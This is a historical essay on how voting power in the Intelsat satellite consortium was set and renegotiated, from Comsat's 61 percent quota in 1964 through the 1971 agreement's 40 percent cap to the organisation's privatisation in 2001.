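The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 authorised a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. Comsat sold half its shares to the public and half to telephone and telegraph companies. Each group elected six directors, and the US president appointed three more. The stock issue in June 1964 sold out on the first day and raised about 196 million dollars, according to a company anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978).

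The members estimated that the satellites and their control equipment would cost 200 million dollars, so Comsat's 61 percent share came to 122 million. Comsat had raised almost the full 200 million by issuing stock. Carter thought the large stock issue was partly a bargaining move, because it let the Americans tell Britain that they could do without its money.

The terms appear in the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office in 1966. Governments signed the main agreement, and each country's signatory signed a second one on money and operations. Carter thought having two documents prevented much quarrelling, because foreign ministries and telephone administrations each had their own to sign.

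Under these agreements, Comsat was both the US signatory and the system's manager. As signatory, it cast the American votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which governed the system. As manager, it ran the system for the committee, drawing up budgets, recommending which satellites to build, choosing contractors and signing contracts in its own name. Comsat could therefore propose a budget and then cast 61 percent of the committee's votes for it.

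The other members had some protection against this because Comsat needed votes besides its own on fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts above 500,000 dollars and its own fee as manager. But the other members had no say over the first satellite, Early Bird, which Comsat had ordered from Hughes Aircraft four months before the agreement. The second agreement exempted existing contracts from its purchasing rules and required the members to pay their shares of what Comsat had already spent, although the committee could adjust the accounts.

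A quota also helped a country's industry. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat and the committee were to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas. European companies that could not yet match American bids would gain little from this rule.

### How the votes worked

Forethought reports that the members' quotas, which set both costs and votes, came from estimates of international telephone traffic. The estimates also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The annex to the second agreement sets these quotas for the nineteen prospective members:

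| Member | Percent of costs and votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France and West Germany, each | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan and Switzerland, each | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members together | 5.7 |

A member needed a quota of 1.5 percent for its own seat on the committee, and smaller members could combine their quotas to share a seat. The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, it made ordinary decisions, such as approving individual ground stations and allotting satellite capacity, by a majority of the votes cast. Comsat could win any such vote alone, but it could not hold a meeting by itself, because a quorum required the members present to have together at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member.

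For the fourteen listed matters, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. With Comsat at 61, that meant 73.5 percent. The other members had 39 percent between them, so they could not pass a proposal over Comsat's opposition, and Comsat needed 12.5 of their 39 points. The list covered most of what would shape the system:

- the type of satellite, launches, large contracts and budgets
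- charges for using the satellites, and general standards for ground stations
- new members' quotas and financial terms, extra contributions, and terms of withdrawal
- adjustments to the accounts, Comsat's fee, the committee's own procedures, and amendments to the second agreement.

Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, four points short of what Comsat needed, so it also needed some European votes. Britain, France and Germany could each supply the missing four points alone. If the three non-European allies sided with Comsat, blocking a decision took more than 26.5 of Europe's 30.5 points. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland together had only 24.8, so the Europeans had to stay united in the committee as they had in the negotiations.

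Europe could block decisions on the first satellites for only sixty days. After that, Comsat needed just 8.5 points from other members, rather than 12.5, to choose the type of satellite for the basic global system, which the members hoped to complete in late 1967. The lower requirement also applied to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental stage before it. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply all the votes Comsat needed. Europe had exactly 30.5 points and could no longer block a decision alone, because blocking now took more than 30.5. The match is so exact that the negotiators must have chosen the 8.5 figure with Canada, Australia and Japan in mind. For later generations of satellites, the requirement stayed at 12.5 points however long the disagreement lasted.

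The Banzhaf index shows how much voting power Canada, Australia and Japan gained after sixty days. In the table, Europe is one voter and these three countries together are another.

| Decision | Percent of votes needed | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half the votes cast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
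| First satellites, after sixty days | 69.5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

On the listed matters, the three non-European allies had no power if Europe voted as a bloc. After sixty days they had as much power as Europe, although Europe had more than three times their votes. Europe's veto over the first satellites could therefore only delay them. Being able to delay them still gave Europe some leverage, because the United States was in a hurry.

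In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. As at the IMF, members could still bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind.

### The limit on dilution

The founders wanted other countries to join, which would reduce their own shares. Under Article XII, all newcomers together could take at most 17 percent, and existing quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American share would fall no lower than

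61.0 × (1 − 0.17) = 50.63 percent.

That was still a majority, so Comsat would keep control of ordinary decisions however many countries joined. Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1 percent, which would have let the American share fall to 49.9 percent, but the annex has 61.0 in both its English and French texts.

| Percent of votes | At the start | With newcomers at 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
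| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for the fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed for the first satellites, after sixty days | 69.5 | 59.1 |

The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan fell below 8.5 percent as soon as the first newcomer received a quota. After sixty days, their votes were then no longer enough for Comsat, which also needed the vote of a newcomer or a European member. Comsat and the three could no longer form a quorum alone either.

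Europe had more to lose from new members, because their votes counted towards the 12.5 points Comsat needed and could replace European ones. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, they and the three non-European allies would together have 12.5 points, enough for Comsat to settle any of the fourteen matters without European votes. At 17 percent, newcomers could supply enough votes without the three allies. The newcomers would seldom all have agreed, but the Americans expected developing countries to be easy to win over. Pakistan, Nigeria, Venezuela and Yemen joined during 1965.

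This happened because the threshold moved with the largest member's votes, whereas the IMF's is a fixed percentage. At the start, Comsat needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 points, or 32 percent. After full dilution, it would have needed 12.5 of 49.4, or 25 percent, which would have made it easier for the United States to find partners.

Apart from the admission of new members, quotas could change mainly through extra contributions. If the system cost more than 200 million dollars, each member could refuse to pay its part of the excess. Others could then pay it, which would raise their quotas and lower that member's. The United States could avoid losing votes this way by paying its part. No provision recalculated quotas as traffic changed, so a European country with fast-growing traffic could not gain votes for that growth until the permanent agreement.

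### The duty to renegotiate

Article IX set a timetable for replacing the interim terms. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system entering service, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had three months to convene an international conference. The members were to try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970.

The recommendations were not on the list of fourteen matters, so Comsat could have used its majority to decide their contents. Article IX guarded against this by requiring a report "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The report had to cover whether to keep the interim arrangements permanently or to create an organisation with a general conference and an international staff. Whatever arrangements the members chose had to be open to every ITU member, protect the money already invested and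 let every participant contribute to general policy.

The timetable required the members to negotiate but not to agree. Under Article XV, the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. If the conference failed, Comsat would keep its majority and its job as manager, so the United States had a reason to bargain slowly. The other members could put pressure on it by threatening to leave. They needed to give only three months' notice, though they would still owe money for existing contracts. The threat was weak in 1964, when they had no other system to join, but it would grow stronger if Europe learned to build and launch its own satellites.

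Both sides expected Europe's position to improve and saw an advantage in leaving the permanent terms until later. The Europeans feared that a permanent agreement would lock in American technology and Comsat's leading role. Carter told Seavey that they liked the word "interim" because it gave them another chance to negotiate once their own industry had advanced. He said this two decades later, but the State Department's paper of February 1964 supports his account. In it, the department predicted that the Europeans would press for assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim one.

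The United States had the opposite reason to settle quickly. The same paper noted that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly on launchers and satellite technology. Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that American negotiators had explained to the Soviet Union why the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the organisation's early years.

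The commitment problem did not prevent a deal, because the United States would soon get much of what it wanted. It would have a working system before anyone else, and the largest say in which satellites to build. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and short-term influence, and adds that the Americans hoped to prolong the interim period as much as possible.

According to Carter, Comsat also hoped to manage so well that the other members would want to keep it in the role. The technology was new, and nobody yet knew how well it would work or what it would earn. By October 1967, more than a year before the committee's deadline, the United States had submitted a paper on the permanent terms, which appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

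## Intelsat's new voting rules, 1969 to 1973

Intelsat's members negotiated their permanent agreement from February 1969 to May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973. The agreement ended the American veto, tied each member's share of the costs to its measured use of the satellites, and set a deadline for Comsat to stop managing the system. The United States had proposed linking shares to use, but had also wanted to keep its veto and have Comsat remain as manager.

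### The American proposal

The U.S. government's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) began with a defect in the interim quotas, which the 1964 negotiators had based mainly on forecasts of telephone traffic in 1968. These forecasts left out uses such as television and data, and took little account of places that would get modern communications for the first time through satellites. American officials expected the fixed quotas to differ greatly from actual use by 1969, and proposed recalculating each member's investment share every year from its use in the previous year.

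Votes on the new governing board would match these shares, except that no member could cast more than 50 percent. Every substantive decision would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, through Comsat, could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone. It would keep its veto, and no other member was large enough to block a decision alone.

Comsat would also stay on as manager until the board proposed a replacement and an assembly of all the members approved it. The board would have needed two-thirds of the votes to propose one, so nobody could have replaced Comsat against its will. The assembly would have given Comsat a second veto, because decisions there needed a majority of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares. Another paper, the U.S. government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, called for the assembly to be "generally of low key importance". American officials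 did expect resistance over Comsat. A list of papers for their delegation includes a draft called "Manager - Fall Back Position", written about three weeks before the conference.

### What the other members wanted

Elliot Richardson's *Welcoming Remarks* (1969) opened the conference in Washington on 24 February. Intelsat had 67 members by then. Leonard Marks, the first chairman of the American delegation, hoped to finish in one meeting. Abbott Washburn took over the delegation at the end of 1969 and then chaired the whole negotiation. He called Marks's hope optimistic in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

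In January, sixteen European governments had asked the conference to decide by consensus, at least in its early rounds. They argued that members who had invested large sums should not have to accept a new use of their money because others had outvoted them. The United States promised to seek consensus but refused to let one or a few members block the outcome. Its officials had a two-thirds vote in mind. With 67 countries voting, 23 would have been needed to block a decision, so the sixteen Europeans could not have done it alone. The United States was denying Europe the kind of protection it wanted for itself on the board.

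The Europeans also wanted a larger share of the satellite contracts. Foreign companies had received less than 1 percent of the contract for the second generation of satellites and 6.5 percent of the third. They were to receive about 35 percent of the fourth, with British companies alone receiving 13.4 percent, although Britain's quota was 7.3 percent. The interim rules had not kept European companies out, and those companies were becoming more capable. But American officials estimated that European participation had added 4.4 million dollars to the cost of the fourth generation. Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and some Latin American countries, which had no plans to build satellites, worried about paying for other countries' industries.

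Intelsat was still a joint venture that acted mostly through Comsat. Many members wanted it to have its own staff and legal personality, which would let it own property and sign contracts. In a legal memorandum, Comsat described legal personality as a way for its partners to reduce Comsat's influence, and warned that the change could cost it several million dollars a year in tax. The State Department thought the tax problem could be solved, and conceded that an organisation that managed itself might need legal personality. Canada and Switzerland argued for a permanent body with its own management, according to the records of the INTELSAT Conference's *Committee I* (1969). The Swiss pointed out that about half the members of the International Telecommunication Union had not joined Intelsat under the existing terms.

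Developing countries had less traffic, so they had less to gain from votes based on use. In the INTELSAT Conference's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait accepted that a member with more money at stake should have a greater say. But it objected that under the new formula fewer than ten countries would hold over two-thirds of the shares and govern Intelsat's policies. Fixed quotas had also concentrated the shares in a few countries, with the United States, Britain, France and West Germany together holding about 71 percent at the end of 1968.

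### The compromise of 1970

Intelsat had 74 members by the spring of 1970 (COMSAT, 1970). Washburn dated the breakthrough to that May, when the conference adopted a package of compromises, drafted by Japan and Australia, on several of the disputes. A package let each government accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another. Japan and Australia were well placed to mediate. They and Canada were the allies whose votes the 1964 rules had made so useful to Comsat, and Japan also shared some of Europe's industrial interests. A "mini-package" settled the remaining disputes in the spring of 1971.

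The table compares the terms that the United States had proposed with those that the members agreed.

| Issue | American position, 1967–69 | Agreement of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment shares | Follow use | Follow use |
| Largest vote on the board | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Substantive board decisions | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all governors but three |
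| Assembly | Majority of members with two-thirds of the shares | One vote per country, two-thirds majority |
| Manager | Comsat, until the board and assembly agreed to replace it | Comsat for up to six years, then a Director General |
| Regional satellites | None, or only with the board's approval | Allowed, after a non-binding finding by the Assembly |
| Legal form | Joint venture | Organisation with legal personality |

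Negotiators spent weeks on regional satellites, which would carry international traffic within one part of the world. European countries and Japan wanted to keep the right to use them so that their electronics companies could build them, according to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The American draft of February 1969 would have let members use only Intelsat's satellites for international public traffic. Malaysia supported a single system because it feared that rich countries would take the most profitable traffic and leave poor ones to pay for the rest.

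Under the compromise, members planning a regional system had to submit it to Intelsat. The Board of Governors would advise the Assembly, which would give its view on whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Washburn said the negotiators argued for a long time over penalties for members that ignored the Assembly's finding, and finally agreed on none.

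The United States still had strong practical influence over regional satellites because Europe did not yet have its own launcher. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told Comsat's president in January 1971 that the United States wanted Europe to help pay for the American space programme after Apollo and to give up developing a separate launcher. In return, Europe wanted a promise that the United States would launch European satellites. In October 1970 Johnson had offered launches for any system that did not receive a negative finding from Intelsat, even if the United States had voted against that system.

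After Comsat complained, Johnson adopted a stricter reading of the draft, under which a regional system would need the support of two-thirds of the Assembly and anything less would count as a negative finding. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of two-thirds backing a system that the United States opposed as harmful to Intelsat. One vote per country therefore seemed safe to him on this issue, since the United States needed only a little over a third of the votes to block a favorable finding. Malaysia's position suggests where the United States might have found those votes. Before the conference, an American official had recommended asking Latin American and African governments for their views on regional systems, according to a memorandum in the National Archives.

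### The new bodies

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) created two bodies in which every member had one vote, and a smaller board with weighted voting.

The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, normally met every two years and decided matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting. The agreement calls it the principal organ, but on general policy it could only express views and make recommendations. Its firmer powers included approving amendments and confirming the choice of Director General. Washburn remembered that amendments also needed the support of about 80 percent of the countries, regardless of their weighted votes. The American draft had required two-thirds of the governments, together holding 80 percent of the investment shares, which would have given the United States a veto.

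The Meeting of Signatories met every year and also decided matters of substance by two-thirds of the signatories present and voting, so Comsat had no more votes there than the smallest telephone administration. The Meeting set general rules for approving ground stations, allotting satellite capacity and fixing charges. It could also raise the ceiling on Intelsat's capital on the Board's recommendation.

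The Board of Governors made most of the decisions that involved money. It planned the satellites, approved budgets and contracts, and set the actual charges. No other body could override it on these matters, because the agreement barred each body from interfering with another's powers. The developing countries won an equal vote on general rules, but when the Board chose which satellites to buy, most of the votes still depended on how much each member used the system.

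A signatory with a large enough investment share had its own governor, and smaller signatories could combine their shares to qualify for one. At first the required share was that of the thirteenth-largest signatory. The Meeting of Signatories then adjusted it every year to keep the number of these governors at about twenty. Five or more signatories from the same region could also jointly appoint a governor, however little they had invested. There could be at most two of these regional governors per region and five in all.

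### How votes followed use

Each signatory's investment share was its percentage of all the signatories' use of Intelsat's satellites. A member that used them little or not at all still held at least 0.05 percent. Votes on the Board changed once a year, when the latest shares took effect on the first day of the Meeting of Signatories.

Members also had to settle up with one another when their shares changed. Under the formula in the American draft of 1969, each signatory paid or received

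(new share − old share) × net worth of the satellite system.

If the system were worth 300 million dollars, a member whose share rose from 2 to 3 percent would pay 3 million, and members whose shares had fallen would receive the same amount between them. The final agreement likewise set each signatory's financial interest at its investment share multiplied by a valuation of Intelsat's assets. Members therefore paid for votes they gained and got money back for votes they lost, without having to persuade the others to vote for the change.

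The Board did not count every use towards votes. The rules here and below come from JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the text. Three kinds of traffic counted:

- international public services, such as telephone calls and television relays
- domestic services that crossed the high seas or another country's territory, such as calls between the American mainland and Hawaii
- domestic services between places that lacked high-capacity land links because of exceptional natural barriers, if the Meeting of Signatories had approved them in advance.

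Other domestic traffic raised a member's investment share, and so its costs, but gave it no votes. Suppose a member accounts for 12 percent of all use, including 3 percentage points of this traffic, and that 90 percent of all use counts towards votes. The member provides 12 percent of the capital but has 10 percent of the votes (9/90). The rule kept a large country from gaining control of an international system by moving its internal telephone traffic onto the satellites.

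### How Article IX worked

No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which gave those with the fewest votes the largest proportional gain. If Comsat was entitled to 50 percent on a board of 20, the other 19 governors would each gain about 0.53 percentage points. That would increase the vote of a governor with 2 percent by about a quarter, and that of a governor with 10 percent by about a twentieth. The cap did not reduce the amount Comsat had to invest.

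The cap alone would not have ended the veto, since 40 percent is more than a third. The members therefore agreed on a second way to pass a decision. The Board was to try for unanimity, and if that failed, a substantive proposal passed with the support of either

- at least four governors holding at least two-thirds of the votes, or
- all the governors but three, whatever their votes.

To defeat a proposal, opponents normally needed at least four governors who together held more than a third of the votes. An abstention helped them as much as a vote against, as with the IMF's special majorities. The following results are for a board of 20 on which everyone else supports the proposal.

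| Governors who withhold support | Their share of the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest, alone | 40 percent | Passes |
| The largest and two others | Over 40 percent | Passes |
| The largest and any three others | Over 40 percent | Fails |
| Four small governors | Under a third | Passes |
| Four or more governors, without the largest | Over a third | Fails |

Comsat thus needed three allies to block a decision, but they could be the three smallest governors on the Board. The requirement for at least four supporters also prevented two or three of the largest members from running Intelsat by themselves.

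The extra seats for regional groups were meant to strengthen small members, but they also made it easier for Comsat, the largest member, to assemble a blocking group. If they increased the Board from 20 to 25 governors, the others would need 22 votes instead of 17 to override Comsat. Comsat would still need only three allies, and would have 24 potential allies instead of 19.

A simple example shows how much power the United States lost under the new rules. Suppose Comsat has 40 percent of the votes and 19 other governors share the rest equally, with about 3.16 percent each. Comsat needs the support of nine of them to pass a proposal and three to block one. The others need eleven governors to block a proposal that Comsat supports and 17 to pass one that it opposes.

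The 20 governors can divide into supporters and opponents in 1,048,576 ways, of which 354,713 pass a proposal. Comsat is among the opponents in only 191 of those. On Coleman's measure, its power to prevent action falls from 1 under a full veto to 0.999. This measure treats all divisions as equally likely, which makes the loss look smaller than it was. The other members were most likely to unite on issues such as Comsat's own contract, where the United States had most wanted a guarantee. On most other issues, Comsat could probably find the three allies it needed to block a proposal.

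The quorum rule worked the same way. A meeting needed either a majority of governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three. Comsat and two other governors therefore could not stop the Board from meeting by staying away. The governors present decided procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote each. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, but two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him, so Comsat could not use its voting weight to turn a procedural question into a substantive one.

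### Why the United States accepted

The United States could have blocked the new agreement, and the interim terms, which favoured Comsat, would have stayed in force. According to the United Nations treaty record, the new agreement needed the approval of two-thirds of the interim agreement's members, who also had to hold at least two-thirds of the old quotas. The American quota had fallen to about 53 percent by the end of 1968, but that was still far more than the third needed to block approval.

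Washburn gave two reasons why Comsat accepted less. Its managers saw that an organisation gaining members so quickly could not remain an American one. They also expected American use to keep growing, but more slowly than everyone else's combined. Because shares would follow use, Comsat's percentage would fall anyway, and a 40 percent cap would take away votes it expected to lose later. Washburn was speaking fourteen years afterwards about an agreement he had helped to make. The American paper of 1967 partly supports him, because it proposed annual recalculation before the conference began. But the paper combined that with a veto, so expecting a smaller share does not fully explain why the United States gave the veto up.

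The American government also had wider interests than Comsat, which had a business to protect. The government wanted Europe's money for the space programme and a system that other countries were willing to join. Washburn thought James McCormack, Comsat's chairman during much of the negotiation, took the outcome almost as a personal defeat. John Johnson, its main negotiator, fought hard for the company but moved on when he lost a point. The delegation usually settled its differences internally or with the State Department, but once took a dispute to the White House.

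The other members could not force the United States to agree, but refusing was becoming riskier. Their threat to leave had been weak in 1964, but it grew more credible as European companies learned to build satellites. The 1971 compromise gave the other members a reason to keep investing in Intelsat while the United States still had most of the technology and the launchers. These pressures probably mattered, though Washburn put more weight on Comsat's recognition that change was inevitable.

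The handover of management was gradual, which gave Comsat time to adjust and made the terms easier for it to accept. Intelsat's own staff took over finance and some administration first, while Comsat kept running the satellites under a contract with the Board. The agreement gave Intelsat six years from its entry into force, until 12 February 1979, to put its permanent executive staff in place under a Director General appointed by the Board, subject to confirmation by the Assembly. The other delegations had wanted the new staff to take control sooner, according to Washburn, but the agreement gave them a date for the end of Comsat's management.

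Comsat also had a chance of further work after 1979, because the Director General had to contract out technical and operational functions "to the maximum extent practicable", with due regard to cost and competence. The agreement allows contracts with one or more competent organisations of various nationalities, or with an international corporation owned by Intelsat, so Comsat would have to compete for work that the 1964 agreement had given it by right. Washburn remembered this as a provision for contracts with Comsat, though the agreement does not guarantee them.

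## Intelsat's falling US share, its rivals and privatisation

Comsat's share of Intelsat fell from about 53 percent at the end of 1968 to 23 percent in 1985 and 18 percent in 1997. After the 1971 agreement, nobody had to negotiate the decline. In the 1980s the United States began to license rivals to Intelsat against the wishes of all the other members. In 2001 the members turned the satellite system into a private company.

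### The American share after 1973

Once each country's share depended on its use of Intelsat, the American share fell as traffic grew faster elsewhere. Cowhey and Aronson (1985), in *The Great Satellite Shootout*, put it at 23 percent, although roughly half of Intelsat's traffic still began or ended in the United States. The two figures are probably consistent, because an international call uses satellite capacity at both ends and Comsat paid only for the American end.

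The table compares the 1964 quotas with investment shares from about 1995, which appear in the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996).

| Member | Percent in 1964 | Percent in about 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 19.1 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| France | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Germany (West Germany in 1964) | 6.1 | 3.6 |
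| Australia | 2.75 | 2.7 |
| China | Not a member | 2.3 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 1.9 |

The American share could also rise. It was 19 percent in 1996, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Jack Gleason, a Commerce Department official, put it at 18 percent the next year (Gleason 1997, *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*). By 1999 it was back at 22 percent, according to *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005), a legal history of the privatisation.

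Falling below one-third of the votes made it harder for Comsat to block decisions. Under the 1971 rules, Comsat could block a decision with any three allies on the Board of Governors only while it held more than a third of the votes itself. Its share had fallen below that level by 1985 at the latest, and at 23 percent it needed allies with more than 10 percent of the votes. With the shares of about 1995, it needed allies with more than 14 percent. It could get that from Britain plus two other governors with about 4 percent between them. Without Britain, it needed Italy, Japan, France and Germany together, or a larger number of small members.

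The other members could also outvote Comsat more easily. With Comsat at 23 percent, they could reach two-thirds of the vote even if members with another 10 percent sided with Comsat, so they no longer needed the support of all but three governors.

The change had little visible effect. Even in 1985, Cowhey and Aronson thought the weighted votes on the Board gave the United States a good chance of blocking a finding against American satellites. The United States suffered its public defeats in the Assembly of Parties, where every country had one vote, so a larger investment share would not have helped.

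### The rule on separate satellites

Those defeats concerned Article XIV(d) of the 1971 agreement, which required members to consult Intelsat before using other satellites for international public traffic. Intelsat's finding on whether such use would cause it "significant economic harm" was not binding.

The harm test protected a subsidy for countries with little traffic. Intelsat kept their prices down by charging the same for a given service on busy and quiet routes, but a rival could undercut it by serving only the busy ones. Critics doubted that the subsidy did much for poor countries, since many countries with little traffic were not poor and ground equipment accounted for most of the differences in cost.

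According to Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, the 1971 negotiators had not expected regional systems to compete on Intelsat's own routes. Even France and Japan, which wanted regional satellites, had agreed that such systems should not compete there. Schwartz counts six separate international systems that went through the procedure in its first decade or so, none of which Intelsat found harmful. They included an American maritime system, Indonesia's Palapa-B, which also served neighbouring countries, and Algeria's use of the Soviet Intersputnik network. The Arab League states proposed Arabsat in 1979, and Intelsat approved it the next year for telephone calls, television and business services.

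Twenty-two European countries proposed the system that became Eutelsat, also in 1979. Their telephone ministries declared that they would not use satellites for this traffic unless they could launch their own. Cowhey and Aronson report that Intelsat apparently accepted this as evidence that it would lose nothing, since it would not have carried the traffic anyway. Under that reasoning, members could pass the harm test by threatening to withhold their business whatever Intelsat decided. Many of the governments judging such cases also had an interest in approving them. The OECD notes that the same telephone administrations usually represented their countries in both Intelsat and Eutelsat.

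Intelsat discouraged an Indonesian plan to use Palapa-B for a regional news service. Its officials defended the European decision by saying that the traffic was fairly small, and they favoured judging later applications by their combined effect. That would have made approval harder for each new system, whatever its size.

### Reagan's determination of 1984

In March 1983 Orion, a small American company with no satellites and no known customers, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch a transatlantic service. It planned to sell capacity to large companies for their internal communications. Four more companies soon applied, including Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), which wanted to serve Latin America.

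Orion's plan threatened Intelsat's business in the Atlantic region, which accounted for about two-thirds of its circuits. Intelsat's consultants estimated that ending its monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36 percent. Orion replied that it would create a new market and that its private services were exempt from the harm test. In October 1983 the Assembly voted unanimously against the plan.

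The main American departments agreed fairly easily on competition, but they disagreed about how freely Intelsat should be allowed to cut its prices in response. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate satellite systems were "required in the national interest", which the 1962 law behind Comsat had left possible. The new companies had to stay out of the public telephone network, get permission from at least one foreign country and consult Intelsat under Article XIV(d). But American officials insisted that Intelsat's finding would not bind the United States. Representative Don Bonker tried to make it binding through a budget bill, but the House of Representatives removed that provision before passing his measure.

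On 31 January 1985 Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. According to Katkin, all 109 members except the United States supported it. The FCC conditionally authorised the new systems that July, and PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Intelsat did not use Article XIV(d) to try to veto the transatlantic systems.

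The vote was almost the reverse of what Johnson had expected in 1971, when he was thinking of European satellites. By his interpretation of the two-thirds rule, American companies would now have had to persuade governments that had just voted against them.

The United States could ignore the vote because other countries needed access to its market. Cowhey and Aronson judged that no rival could seriously threaten Intelsat without carrying American traffic, and that no government had seriously considered challenging the monopoly until the United States did. The United States held 23 percent of the votes but controlled one end of about half the traffic.

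It could not open foreign markets in the same way. The GAO cites FCC data showing that 71 percent of Intelsat's signatories also regulated their national markets and decided, for example, which satellite companies could operate there. Satellite companies complained that some countries licensed ground stations only for use with Intelsat, or refused to connect rivals to the telephone network. Signatories had a financial reason to do this because they shared in Intelsat's earnings.

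Meanwhile, Intelsat gradually relaxed the harm test, a change a State Department official attributed to American pressure. It allowed separate systems to carry more and more public telephone traffic, and the FCC loosened its own limits as it did so. The Assembly dropped the test in April 1997.

### Competition from cables

While the 1984 conditions kept new satellite companies out of the telephone market, cables took much of Intelsat's traffic. According to Gleason's figures for the North Atlantic, a cable laid in 1965 added 138 voice paths at 365,000 dollars per path, the first fibre-optic cable added 37,800 at 3,600 dollars each in 1988, and a later pair of cables added 600,000 at about 1,000 dollars each. Fibre also avoided the delay on satellite calls that AT&T had warned about in the 1960s.

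Fibre-optic cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. By then they carried three times as many international calls to and from the United States as satellites did, excluding calls to Canada and Mexico. Intelsat was still strong in transoceanic television, and 73 countries relied entirely on satellites for their international connections. But by 2000 Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit.

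### The move to a private company

Intelsat's competitors wanted to end its exemption from taxes and lawsuits. American officials hoped that foreign telephone administrations would open their markets once they had less of a stake in Intelsat's success. Intelsat's managers wanted to make decisions faster. In 1998 its Director General told Congress that the organisation had to seek consensus among 143 members and could not sell directly to the public.

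Many developing countries were more worried about keeping their service. In 1996 the United States proposed a modest change that would keep a smaller Intelsat and have a private affiliate offer newer services. The GAO found too little support for abolishing the treaty organisation, because nearly all members wanted to keep some part of it.

In 1998 the House of Representatives voted 403 to 16 for a bill by Representative Thomas Bliley to privatise Intelsat completely, but the Senate did not take it up. In 1999 Intelsat's Assembly decided to turn the organisation into a private company, with the United States playing a leading part.

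Soon afterwards, the Board of Governors listed seven reasons why the old structure could not last. Among them were slow decisions that competitors could scrutinise, the owners' unlimited liability, limited access to the stock market, and the link between investment and use. That link had kept votes in line with traffic since 1973, but it meant that Intelsat raised most of its capital from its own users, many of which also owned other satellite systems. By the late 1990s, Intelsat's managers and many signatories complained that members were reluctant to commit the money it needed.

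In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, although the State Department had warned that a unilateral law might be counterproductive. The Act barred Intelsat from expanding its services to the United States until it met a list of conditions. If it missed the deadlines, it would lose the American market for everything except core services, mainly telephone calls and occasional television broadcasts. Complying would allow it to sell services within the United States for the first time.

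The conditions required the new company to sell shares to outside investors to dilute the old signatories' holdings, give up its treaty privileges and stop reviewing rivals' satellites. The Act came too late to explain the 1999 decision, though Bliley's bill had already shown the other members what Congress might do. The Act had more effect on the terms and timing of privatisation. Comsat could not have imposed such terms on the Board with its 22 percent of the votes, and the threat from Congress worked only because Intelsat needed to keep its American customers.

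Intelsat transferred its satellites to the new company in July 2001. A small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), remained to supervise the company. ITSO has 149 member states but no satellites, and the ORBIT Act barred it from owning any part of the company. Under an agreement between them, the company funds ITSO, maintains worldwide coverage and gives customers non-discriminatory access. The company also had to guarantee service and prices by contract for countries that depended heavily on it, but the last of those contracts expired in 2019, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

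Private investors bought the company for 5 billion dollars in 2005, and it later went through bankruptcy. SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, bought it for 3.1 billion dollars in July 2025. ITSO (2026) now describes its mission as making sure that SES meets the public service obligations.

### How much the votes mattered

Adjustable votes may have kept Intelsat together for almost three decades, because countries with growing traffic did not have to ask the others for more votes. Comsat's share fell from a majority to about a fifth, Italy and Japan doubled their 1964 shares, and membership grew from 67 in early 1969 to 139 in 1996. The members fought over contracts, prices and rival satellites, but there is little sign of a serious fight over voting shares after 1973.

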